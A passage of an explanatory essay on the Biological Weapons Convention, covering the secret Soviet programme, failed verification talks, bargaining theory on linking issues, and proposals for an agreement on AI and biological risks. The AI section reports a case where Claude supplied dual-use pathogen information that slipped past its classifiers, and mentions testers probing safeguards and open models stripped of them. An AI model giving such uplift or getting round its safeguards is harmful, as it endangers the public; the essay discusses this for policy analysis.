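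Much of the chemical inspection system would not have transferred easily to biological weapons, however. Inspectors can check whether a plant's output of a listed chemical matches its records, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. Russia was also more secretive about biology. It signed the CWC in 1993, but by May 1996 it had still not let British or American visitors into its military biological sites, as it had agreed in principle to do a year earlier. In a joint treaty, that refusal could have held up the chemical ban. Britain had put biological weapons first because they were easier to ban, but by the 1990s they had become harder to inspect than chemical weapons.

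## The Soviet programme and the failure to add verification

The BWC took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositaries. By then the Soviet government had spent more than three years expanding its biological weapons programme, and it secretly continued the programme after the treaty became binding. Other governments had no right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Governments have been trying since the 1980s to add a way of checking compliance to the treaty, and they were still negotiating in late 2026.

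### The programme after 1972

Soviet leaders enlarged the programme partly to exploit new methods in molecular genetics. Leitenberg describes four main branches. Three belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and the fourth was Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name. Together they ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a military test range. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to begin production if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. A small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept the programme going.

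Using civilian bodies also made the work hard for outsiders to recognise, because a health or agriculture ministry has ordinary reasons to study dangerous microbes.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference.

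Under the treaty, the United States could either consult the Soviet government, which repeated the story about meat, or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States never made a complaint. Independent scientists could not settle the matter either. Matthew Meselson, whose papers had helped persuade Kissinger in 1969, found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

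Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been at the time. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that bad meat could not explain.

The automatic investigation proposed in the British draft of 1969 would probably not have helped at Sverdlovsk, because the victims' own government had something to hide.

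### Whether Soviet officials thought the renunciation was a hoax

Ken Alibek, the best-known witness to Soviet disbelief, joined Biopreparat in 1975, became its first deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Wampler also reports that Soviet officials doubted the renunciation.

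Alibek is a good source for what people inside Biopreparat believed, but a weak one for why Soviet leaders expanded the programme, because he joined about four years after they made the decision. He also wrote after defecting, when the belief that the Americans were cheating helped explain his career. Biopreparat's managers had an interest in spreading that belief, since an American programme would justify a Soviet one.

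Soviet scientists could plausibly have believed that the United States was working on biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet government had been falsely accusing the United States of using them since 1949, so its scientists had heard such claims for decades. The American double agent's false reports then seemed to confirm the claims. But Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site for the supposed work, and the Central Committee papers of 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. This fits Leitenberg's view that the deception did not cause the violation.

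Soviet disbelief that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme probably did more to help the Soviet programme keep its staff and funding than to bring it into existence. Inspections might have weakened that disbelief, as the 1991 tour did for Alibek. However, the Soviet Union had started work on biological weapons in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had a programme, so its leaders had not needed an American threat to begin.

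### The admission of 1992

The Politburo discussed the programme from November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems". Officials proposed destroying the stockpile and keeping everything else, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. In March 1990 the British and American governments jointly asked Moscow to close the programme. Their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although the Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

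Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that work had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. In September, after further defections, Britain and the United States said the work was still going on. They got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised access to its defence ministry's biological sites. Talks on carrying out the agreement ended without success in 1996.

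American and European conversion programmes achieved more than the statement did. They paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the donors gained access to those sites. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014, when Leitenberg told Congress that nobody outside could know whether weapons work continued there.

### Declarations and investigations of use

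While the Soviet programme was still secret, the parties had begun to strengthen the treaty without amending it. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, explain that an amendment would have taken a long time and might have damaged the treaty's authority unless nearly all the parties agreed to it. The review conferences relied on political agreements instead. In 1980 the parties agreed that any of them could call a meeting of experts to discuss a problem. In 1986 and 1987 they added annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

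Nearly 40 of the more than 100 parties had made declarations by the time the three scientists wrote. States without such laboratories or outbreaks were not explicitly required to file anything, so the low number is not by itself evidence of neglect.

The Soviet declaration listed eight laboratories at the highest level of containment, none of them military, and four military ones at the next level down. The Soviet Union also volunteered information about a military institute in Sverdlovsk that had no containment laboratory. The declaration gave other governments useful names and addresses but concealed the purpose of the work. Nobody had the right to visit the sites and check the descriptions, so the parties were relying on the honesty of the Soviet government, which they had more reason to doubt than any other.

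Governments made a more useful change outside the treaty. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate any member state's report of a chemical, biological or toxin attack, and it unanimously confirmed the request in 1988. This revived a role Britain had proposed for the Secretary-General in 1969. The arrangement avoided the Security Council's veto, but it covered only the use of weapons, and investigators still needed a country's consent to enter.

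### The expert study and the protocol talks

The third review conference, in 1991, asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, sampling and inspections. It found that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could make cheating harder to hide. Sweden had argued something close to this in 1968. A special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began in January 1995.

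Under the draft protocol, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have made routine visits to some of them, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or an alleged attack. A council of member states, none of which had a veto, would have handled these requests.

The negotiators spent years on matters that the 1971 text had left vague. States could not declare vaccine plants until they had agreed on what a vaccine was, and the agreed definition was more than fifty words long. Russia proposed threshold quantities for dangerous agents. Critics feared that a threshold would make small amounts look legal whatever their purpose, and a living organism can quickly be grown in quantity. Australia, Canada, Sweden and four other countries submitted a joint paper on visits that did not depend on an accusation. Drug companies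 worried that such visits would expose commercial secrets. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to limit export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused to give up those controls.

The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text in spring 2001. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said no redrafting would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The talks stopped. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

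The American objection was partly valid, because a government could have hidden a small weapons programme from occasional visits. But no verification system could have met the standard it set. A programme on the Soviet scale needed dozens of sites and many thousands of staff, and false declarations about so many sites would have given inspectors and defectors more chances to expose it. The American decision ended the talks, although disputes over thresholds and export controls might have prevented agreement even if Washington had accepted the chairman's text.

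### The working group set up in 2022

The parties did not formally return to verification until the ninth review conference in December 2022. They created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification was one of its seven subjects, which also included scientific developments, declarations and help for victims of an attack. The group works by consensus. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), did not change the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

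The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. According to *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report on the February meeting by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie, delegates clearly agreed that the next review conference should create another group to work on verification. They disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Some delegations objected that other articles also contained prohibitions, while others wanted the group to cover Article X, which promises peaceful cooperation.

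Even if the parties agreed on this plan, verification would still be a long way off. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would study inspections, compulsory declarations and investigations. It would report to the eleventh review conference, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. The draft would also raise the treaty's permanent staff from four to seven and create bodies to review scientific developments and promote cooperation.

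The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty and pioneer an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to use the political opening instead of picking over the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* found little substance in the promise, which followed two decades of American opposition to verification. The sceptical view has held up better so far, since American delegates were still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures in August 2026.

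The group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report by the end of that session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates the group's progress, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the hardest dispute was over trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports. The same dispute had troubled the protocol talks in the 1990s.

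UNODA scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. In a message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The parties were to choose dates for the tenth review conference, due in 2027, at their annual meeting the week after the session. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement.

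### Whether a weak treaty was better than none

Critics can fairly call the treaty a false assurance. By joining it, the Soviet Union told the world that it had given up biological weapons when it was building more of them, and its declarations in the 1980s added detail to that false picture. The American government was not reassured for long, and publicly accused the Soviet Union within five years of the treaty taking effect. Countries without large intelligence services depended more on what the Soviet Union chose to declare.

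The treaty has also proved hard to strengthen. Because the parties decide by consensus, any of them can block new measures, and governments that had already accepted the ban could refuse inspections without losing its benefits. But the obstacles to inspections were largely the same in 2001 as in 1971, so insisting on inspections at the start would probably not have produced them.

The treaty's defenders point to the countries that did not build biological weapons. CBW Events argues that the weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. Membership grew from more than 100 states in 1991 to 189 by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty produced, because many governments may have avoided biological weapons for the same reason Nixon did, which was that they seemed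 to have little military use. Several countries also started programmes after 1972. But they hid them, and no government has openly claimed a right to biological weapons in the way the United States claimed a right to chemical weapons when it resumed production in 1987.

The defenders have a stronger case about the Soviet programme. It was long established, and probably already expanding, when the treaty opened for signature. Refusing to sign an unverified treaty would not have stopped the programme, and would have left other governments with no legal basis for their protests in 1990.

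## When settling the easier issue first helps

Britain's plan reflected a common choice in negotiations, between settling several issues together and taking them one at a time. Writers on bargaining have found good reasons for both. The better choice depends largely on whether a government would accept a part of the package it dislikes to get the rest.

### Splitting and joining issues

The American lawyer Roger Fisher argued in "Fractionating Conflict" (1964) that governments could reduce the risk of war by dividing disputes into their smallest parts, because a concession on a small matter would not feel like a defeat in a wider struggle. Governments could also decide each matter on its merits and make progress on some while others stayed open.

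Fisher recognised that the subject of a negotiation could be too narrow. Several countries would struggle to share one radio frequency, but they might agree if the talks covered enough frequencies for each to have one. He advised widening the subject until both sides could gain from a deal, and usually no further. By this rule, biological weapons were a large enough subject on their own if both superpowers expected to gain from banning them.

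Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, considered why governments link issues. Most of the well-known proposals for linkage looked like attempts to use power over one issue to win on another. But they also saw that linkage can benefit both sides when two states have different priorities, because each can give way on the issue it cares less about.

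Joining issues can also help states be honest about their priorities. In the model from *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, a party that negotiates one issue at a time will lie about which matters more to it, but if the issues are bundled, it can tell the truth and get a larger concession where it most wants one.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding or removing an issue can create a deal that both sides would accept, improve an existing one or make agreement impossible. It can also just help the stronger side. Larger packages are more complicated, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early writers on linkage stressed the extra burden of negotiating them.

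*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) proves that, under its model's assumptions, both parties do best by bargaining over all the issues as a package. However, *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?* (Lang and Rosenthal, 2001) concludes that requiring every offer to cover every issue may harm one or both parties. The two results are compatible because being free to propose a package is different from being required to. In Geneva, supporters of a joint treaty wanted something close to a compulsory package.

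The best historical evidence on linking issues is *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012), which studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed. Offers to link trade to the alliance substantially raised the chance of agreement. A laboratory experiment in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* likewise found that good deals depended heavily on being able to bundle issues. These findings support adding an issue that attracts the reluctant party, as a trade concession does. The chemical ban did not attract the United States, which regarded an unverified ban as a disadvantage.

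### An example with two vetoes

Suppose two states, the West and the East, can each veto any treaty, and each accepts a treaty only if it would be better off than it would be without one. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much each state would gain or lose from each ban.

| Case | West: biological, chemical | East: biological, chemical | Value of the package | Outcome as a package | Outcome if separate |
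|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | +2, −3 | +1, +4 | West −1, East +5 | No treaty | Biological ban only |
| (b) | +4, −3 | +1, +4 | West +1, East +5 | Both bans | Biological ban only |
| (c) | +4, −3 | −1, +4 | West +1, East +3 | Both bans | No treaty |

In case (a), the West would lose more from the chemical ban than it would gain from the biological one, so it vetoes the package. Separation secures a biological ban that both states want. In case (b), the West wants the biological ban enough to accept the chemical one with it, so separation gives up the chance of a chemical ban. In case (c), the East would also lose from a biological ban on its own. If the bans are separated, the West vetoes the chemical one and the East vetoes the biological one, so only the package can pass.

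The West prefers separation even in case (b), because it gains 4 from the biological ban alone and only 1 from banning both. The East can insist on banning both, but it has to be willing to refuse a biological treaty that would leave it slightly better off. The West may doubt that the East would refuse.

Adding a third issue could also save the package in case (a). If the East accepted inspections worth 2 to the West and −2 to the East, the package would be worth 1 to the West and 3 to the East, so both would sign. But in 1970 the Soviet Union would not consider inspections.

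American delegates in 1970 argued as if they were in case (a), since they would not accept an unverified chemical ban whatever else the treaty included. Roshchin's argument fits case (b), because he claimed that public demand for both bans was pressuring governments that wanted to keep gas. Critics warned that a separate treaty would speed up the chemical arms race and undermine the Geneva Protocol. Their warnings fit case (c), because they implied that a biological ban alone would do harm.

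Case (a) is the most likely, because the internal papers show that officials valued the chemical stockpile and did not consider a biological treaty a high priority. The papers are better evidence than the American refusal, which does not rule out case (b) because a Western government in that position would have had the same reason to refuse. The Soviet government also showed, by accepting a separate treaty in March 1971, that it did not expect to lose from one, at least by then.

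Nixon's renunciation changed these values for both sides, because the United States would now give up its biological weapons with or without a treaty. Nixon had already obtained the savings and political credit. If those made up 2 of the West's 4 points in case (b), a biological treaty was now worth only 2 points to the West, and case (b) became case (a). Critics who held out for a package therefore had less to bargain with.

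The East should also have valued a treaty less, since it already had American disarmament without giving anything up. Suppose its +1 consisted of 2 for American disarmament and −1 for giving up its own weapons. After the renunciation, a treaty would add only a legal guarantee, worth perhaps half a point, so the East would lose half a point overall. With the West's values from case (a), neither a package nor a separate treaty could then pass. The Soviet Union still accepted a separate treaty, perhaps because it doubted the renunciation or expected to give up little by its own promise.

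### How long each treaty takes

Governments can change their minds, so a joint treaty that fails this year may pass later. Suppose, again for illustration, that a separate biological treaty has a 30 per cent chance of agreement each year and a joint treaty has 5 per cent. If those chances stay the same, the average wait is one divided by the annual chance, or about 3.3 years for the biological treaty and 20 for the joint one.

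Separation therefore brings the biological ban forward by about 16.7 years, but it may delay the chemical ban. If the chemical talks begin only after the biological treaty, and also have a 5 per cent chance of success each year, the chemical ban arrives after 23.3 years on average instead of 20, a delay of 3.3 years.

Splitting the issues may also make a chemical treaty less likely in any given year. If a year of the chemical ban is worth as much as a year of the biological ban, the joint treaty is the better choice once separation delays the chemical ban by more than 16.7 years. The wait for a chemical treaty after the split would then be 33.3 years, which corresponds to a fall of two-fifths in its annual chance, from 5 to 3 per cent.

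The break-even point depends on how much each ban is worth. If *b* is the value of a year of the biological ban and *c* the value of a year of the chemical one, the annual chance at which the two plans are equal is:

0.06 ÷ (1 + *b*/*c*)

If the chemical ban is worth twice as much as the biological one, separating the negotiations is worse than combining them when the annual chance falls below 4 per cent. If it is worth more than five times as much, separating them is worse even if the chance stays at 5 per cent, because negotiators spend years on the biological treaty first. They could avoid that loss by holding both sets of talks at once.

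Governments that care more about the near future have a stronger reason to separate the negotiations. If they value the two bans equally and treat each year's benefit as worth 5 per cent less than the previous year's, separation is the better choice unless the chance of a chemical treaty falls below about 0.9 per cent.

The actual delay of almost 21 years is weak evidence of whether separation lowered the chance of a chemical treaty. A wait of more than 20 years would happen about 36 per cent of the time if the annual chance of a treaty were 5 per cent, and about 54 per cent of the time if it were 3 per cent. The annual chance also changed a great deal over the period, most of all when the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987.

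### What an early agreement does to later talks

Negotiators often advise settling easy issues first to build trust and momentum. *The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999) gives a different reason. In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over two goods. Both know what the easy good is worth to the buyer, but only the buyer knows what the hard one is worth. If each deal takes effect as soon as it is reached, a buyer who places a low value on the hard good can prove it by conceding on the easy good and waiting for the seller to make up for it later. A buyer who valued the hard good highly would lose too much from the concession and the delay to do the same.

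If deals take effect only once the parties have settled everything, how easy an issue is to settle no longer affects which one goes first. When the order matters, the parties start with the larger issue. Busch and Horstmann also found that both parties prefer deals to take effect immediately.

If the model is right, an early agreement builds useful trust only when governments give up something they value. The United States gave up biological weapons that its own officials thought nearly useless, so other governments learned little about what it might accept on gas. The Soviet Union conceded more by dropping its demand for a single treaty covering both kinds of weapons.

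An early treaty can also supply wording and institutions for the next one. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, which draws lessons for climate policy, observes that international regimes generally grow broader and deeper as the parties gain confidence in one another. Sabel and Victor recommend dividing the climate problem into parts that small groups of countries can work on, so that diplomats can join the resulting agreements later. The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the BWC's way of defining weapons by their purpose, but the BWC had set up no organisation that could have taken on chemical weapons as well.

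The same precedent can do harm if the first treaty is weak. Fisher thought governments could limit a precedent by what they said when they set it. American officials later tried this with the BWC, but the Soviet bloc had already copied the treaty's complaints procedure for chemical weapons.

The loss of bargaining power may be more serious. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2013) models two players who bargain over one pie now and another that will arrive at an uncertain date. Each prefers a different pie, and neither can make a binding promise about the later one. The players often leave part of the first pie undivided so they can trade it for part of the second. Suppose each player values its less preferred pie half as much as its preferred one, and both discount the next period by 5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, they will leave about 45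 per cent of the first pie undivided if the second has more than about a 3.5 per cent chance of arriving in each period.

The parties to the BWC agreed to the biological ban without keeping any leverage for the chemical negotiations. They could have given the non-aligned states some leverage by having the ban expire unless a chemical treaty followed within a set time. But this would have put the ban at risk, and it would have pressured only governments that valued the ban highly.

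A joint treaty might also have been easier to enforce. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* argues that when two issues are independent, linking them lets states use spare enforcement power from one on the other. A government that badly wanted others to keep the chemical ban would then hesitate to break the biological one, because the others could abandon the chemical ban in response. However, this threat works only if someone can detect the violation.

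### The test ban and the ozone treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how long the harder part of a problem can remain unsolved after the easier part is settled. Governments did not adopt the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. In the meantime the nuclear powers tested underground, so weapons designers could keep working. Underground testing also greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed some of the pressure for a complete ban. The 1996 text could not take effect until 44 named states had ratified it. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that hopes of American ratification gave way to pessimism under President Obama.

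Holding out for a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 might have been worse, because the superpowers could not agree on inspections for underground tests and might have kept testing in the atmosphere while they argued. As with chemical weapons, the partial treaty may have reduced the pressure for a complete one, but it did not create the main obstacle.

Governments moved much faster on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. In September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, and in 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* uses the protocol as an example of a narrow agreement on a major problem.

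The Vienna Convention was only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. The protocol also let the parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Governments followed a similar plan for climate change, with a general convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. But Kyoto required only modest cuts from rich countries, and the United States never ratified it.

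The two early treaties also differed in what they left to negotiate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty settled the part of the problem that worried the public most. The Vienna Convention settled almost nothing of substance, so governments that wanted limits on CFCs lost no leverage by signing it. The BWC was closer to the test ban because it completely banned one kind of weapon and left the more useful kind for later. But armies had been using chemicals rather than germs, so a biological treaty did not remove the main cause of public concern as moving nuclear tests underground had.

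## What a separate agreement on biological risks from AI would cover

A separate agreement on AI and biological weapons is still only an outline. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 23 September 2026 he urged the UN Security Council to begin with limited agreements, such as one banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

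The BWC already prohibits most of what such a ban would cover, because it applies whether or not a state develops the weapons with AI. A new ban would therefore add little unless it came with AI-bio limits, meaning rules to stop AI systems from helping anyone make or use the weapons. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity, treat general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate problems of prevention. Governments have also discussed alerting one another to AI incidents. An agreement could cover any or all of these:

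| Subject | Who would be bound | What would be checked | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI models | Companies that train the most capable models | How much a model helps with biological weapons, and whether its safeguards hold | Tests before release, repeated by outside evaluators |
| Biological design tools | Universities and companies that build them | Whether a tool can do something dangerous, and who can use it | Risk assessment before publication, approval of users |
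| Pathogen data | Databases, research funders and laboratories | Who obtains the most sensitive data | Identity checks and access records |
| DNA synthesis | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or machines for making it | What a customer orders and who the customer is | Screening software, customer checks and test orders by inspectors |
| Incident alerts | Governments, and companies through national law | Whether serious cases are reported promptly | A shared definition and a direct channel |

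### Tests and safeguards for general models

General models such as Claude and ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Under an agreement, governments would require developers to measure how much more someone trying to make a biological weapon could do with a model than without it. Testers would also try to get past the model's safeguards. Outside evaluators would need to repeat some of the tests, because a company has a commercial interest in passing its own.

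The main American developers already test their models voluntarily, and their thresholds are similar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model's biological capability "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered help for people with low to medium resources. Anthropic tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in biology and other areas and publishes its risk reports.

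In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more capable model Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the release in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary.

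Classifiers struggle with research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could help someone develop a biological weapon, and Google reported one user who had tried to write a guide to making such a weapon. Nathan Paxton, who reviews both reports in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, notes that in one case Claude supplied information because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at attenuation, which normally means weakening a microbe. Anthropic had tried to judge users' intentions from the pathogens involved and from signs such as a user's country, institution or concealed identity. Two rival governments could apply those criteria to the same laboratory and reach opposite conclusions.

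Open models are a bigger problem for an agreement. A company can run classifiers on a model it hosts, but anyone who downloads an open model can modify it without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open. A rule that set the same safeguards everywhere would therefore require more of China than of the United States. They advise American negotiators not to press China on this, because Chinese officials would see it as an attempt to hold back their industry and the American government itself encourages open models. But an agreement that exempted open models would leave out some of the most capable systems available to terrorists.

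Existing laws mostly require companies to have a process for managing the risk, and let the companies set the biological thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which lists biological weapons among the risks they must examine. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

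American federal policy relies more on cooperation with the companies. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for them to work with the government on the risks of their models. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from the public until the government lifted the controls on it. American officials can already hold back a model, but an international agreement would need a standard that other governments could apply too.

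In the second version of their AI safety governance framework, published in September 2025, Chinese authorities also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since both governments have acknowledged the risk, they would not have to begin by persuading each other that it exists.

### How much help the models give

The case for strict limits depends on how much AI adds to what people can already do. By early 2025, models had overtaken many specialists on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared AI systems with virologists on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent correctly, while the virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their expertise.

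AI helped less with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

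These results are compatible because knowing how to fix an experiment is different from having the skill to carry it out. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and it did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

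In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) doubts that better designs would change much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to deploy, and that AI does not remove the reasons against using them. He says they have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, but this overlooks the Japanese attacks in China during the Second World War.

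His argument applies better to governments than to terrorists. A general wants a weapon with predictable effects, but a group that wants to cause panic may not care. Governments did not carry out the attacks Lewis mentions. AI might also reduce some operational difficulties, since a model that can help design an agent may be able to help with planning too.

### Biological design tools and pathogen data

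Researchers use specialised AI tools, trained on biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, to design new molecules or organisms. Lewis reports that calls for an international agreement grew in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The researchers intended the viruses as treatments.

A rule for general models could easily miss these tools. University groups build many of them, often with far less computing power than a chatbot needs, so regulators who used computing power to decide which models to test would overlook most of them. The groups also publish the code so that other scientists can check and extend the work. A separate agreement could instead ask developers to assess what a tool can do before they publish it. They could then release most tools freely and give only approved researchers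 access to the few dangerous ones.

Reviewers would need to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous capability, and universities would resist delays to ordinary research. Enforcement would also be difficult, because thousands of laboratories are harder for a government to track than a handful of companies with huge data centres.

Controls on data would apply earlier, before a design tool is trained. A tool can learn only from the data its developers have, so governments could restrict the small share of pathogen data that would most improve a dangerous tool. In 2025, the developers of Evo 2, a model that analyzes and generates genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Under an agreement, database operators would check the identity of anyone requesting the restricted data and record who received it.

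This would work only for unpublished data, because nobody can retrieve what thousands of researchers have already downloaded. Vaccine developers and public health agencies also need information about dangerous pathogens quickly during an outbreak. Poorer countries might suspect rich ones of using security as an excuse to keep valuable science to themselves. BWC members already have a similar dispute over access to biological materials and technology.

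### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs an organism on a computer still has to make it, and often starts by buying synthetic DNA. Many suppliers check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying them. An agreement would make these checks compulsory everywhere, so that a customer refused by one supplier could not go to a careless one abroad. Inspectors could place harmless test orders to see whether a company noticed them. These tests would reveal little about the company's customers or technology.

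Screening both orders and customers is the measure with the clearest support from American and Chinese experts. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) called for this screening to be mandatory, in line with each country's laws. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) came out of unofficial talks between specialists. It also supported technical guardrails for AI in biology, joint assessment of new risks, and standards for overseeing research that could be misused. The statement commits neither government, but it suggests that the subject is not too sensitive for Chinese and American experts to discuss.

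American policy was moving slowly in the same direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the federal screening rules within 90 days. His AI Action Plan that July proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. This condition would not apply to buyers without federal funding, so mandatory screening would need legislation.

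Unlike rules for AI models, screening works whichever model a person used, including an open one with its safeguards removed. It also requires nothing of AI companies, so governments could agree on it without deciding how capable a model may be or who should test it. But screening would not stop someone from growing a microbe found in nature, and the software would need regular updates as AI tools produced sequences unlike those on the list.

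### Incident alerts

Governments have made the most progress on alerts. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel as a direct one for serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a further summit in November that a new dialogue in Shenzhen would also involve sharing testing methods.

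The channel covers AI incidents generally, so a biological agreement would have to define which events to report, such as a user coming close to obtaining dangerous help, a safeguard failing across many accounts, or the theft of a model without its protections. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council in September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

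Alerts would be most useful against terrorists, whom both governments want to stop, and less useful if the suspect worked for a state. A company that found signs of a government programme might tell its own government, which would have reasons to keep the information secret, and no government would report itself. The details of an incident could also teach others how to repeat it, so governments would have to limit who saw them.

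### The broader proposals

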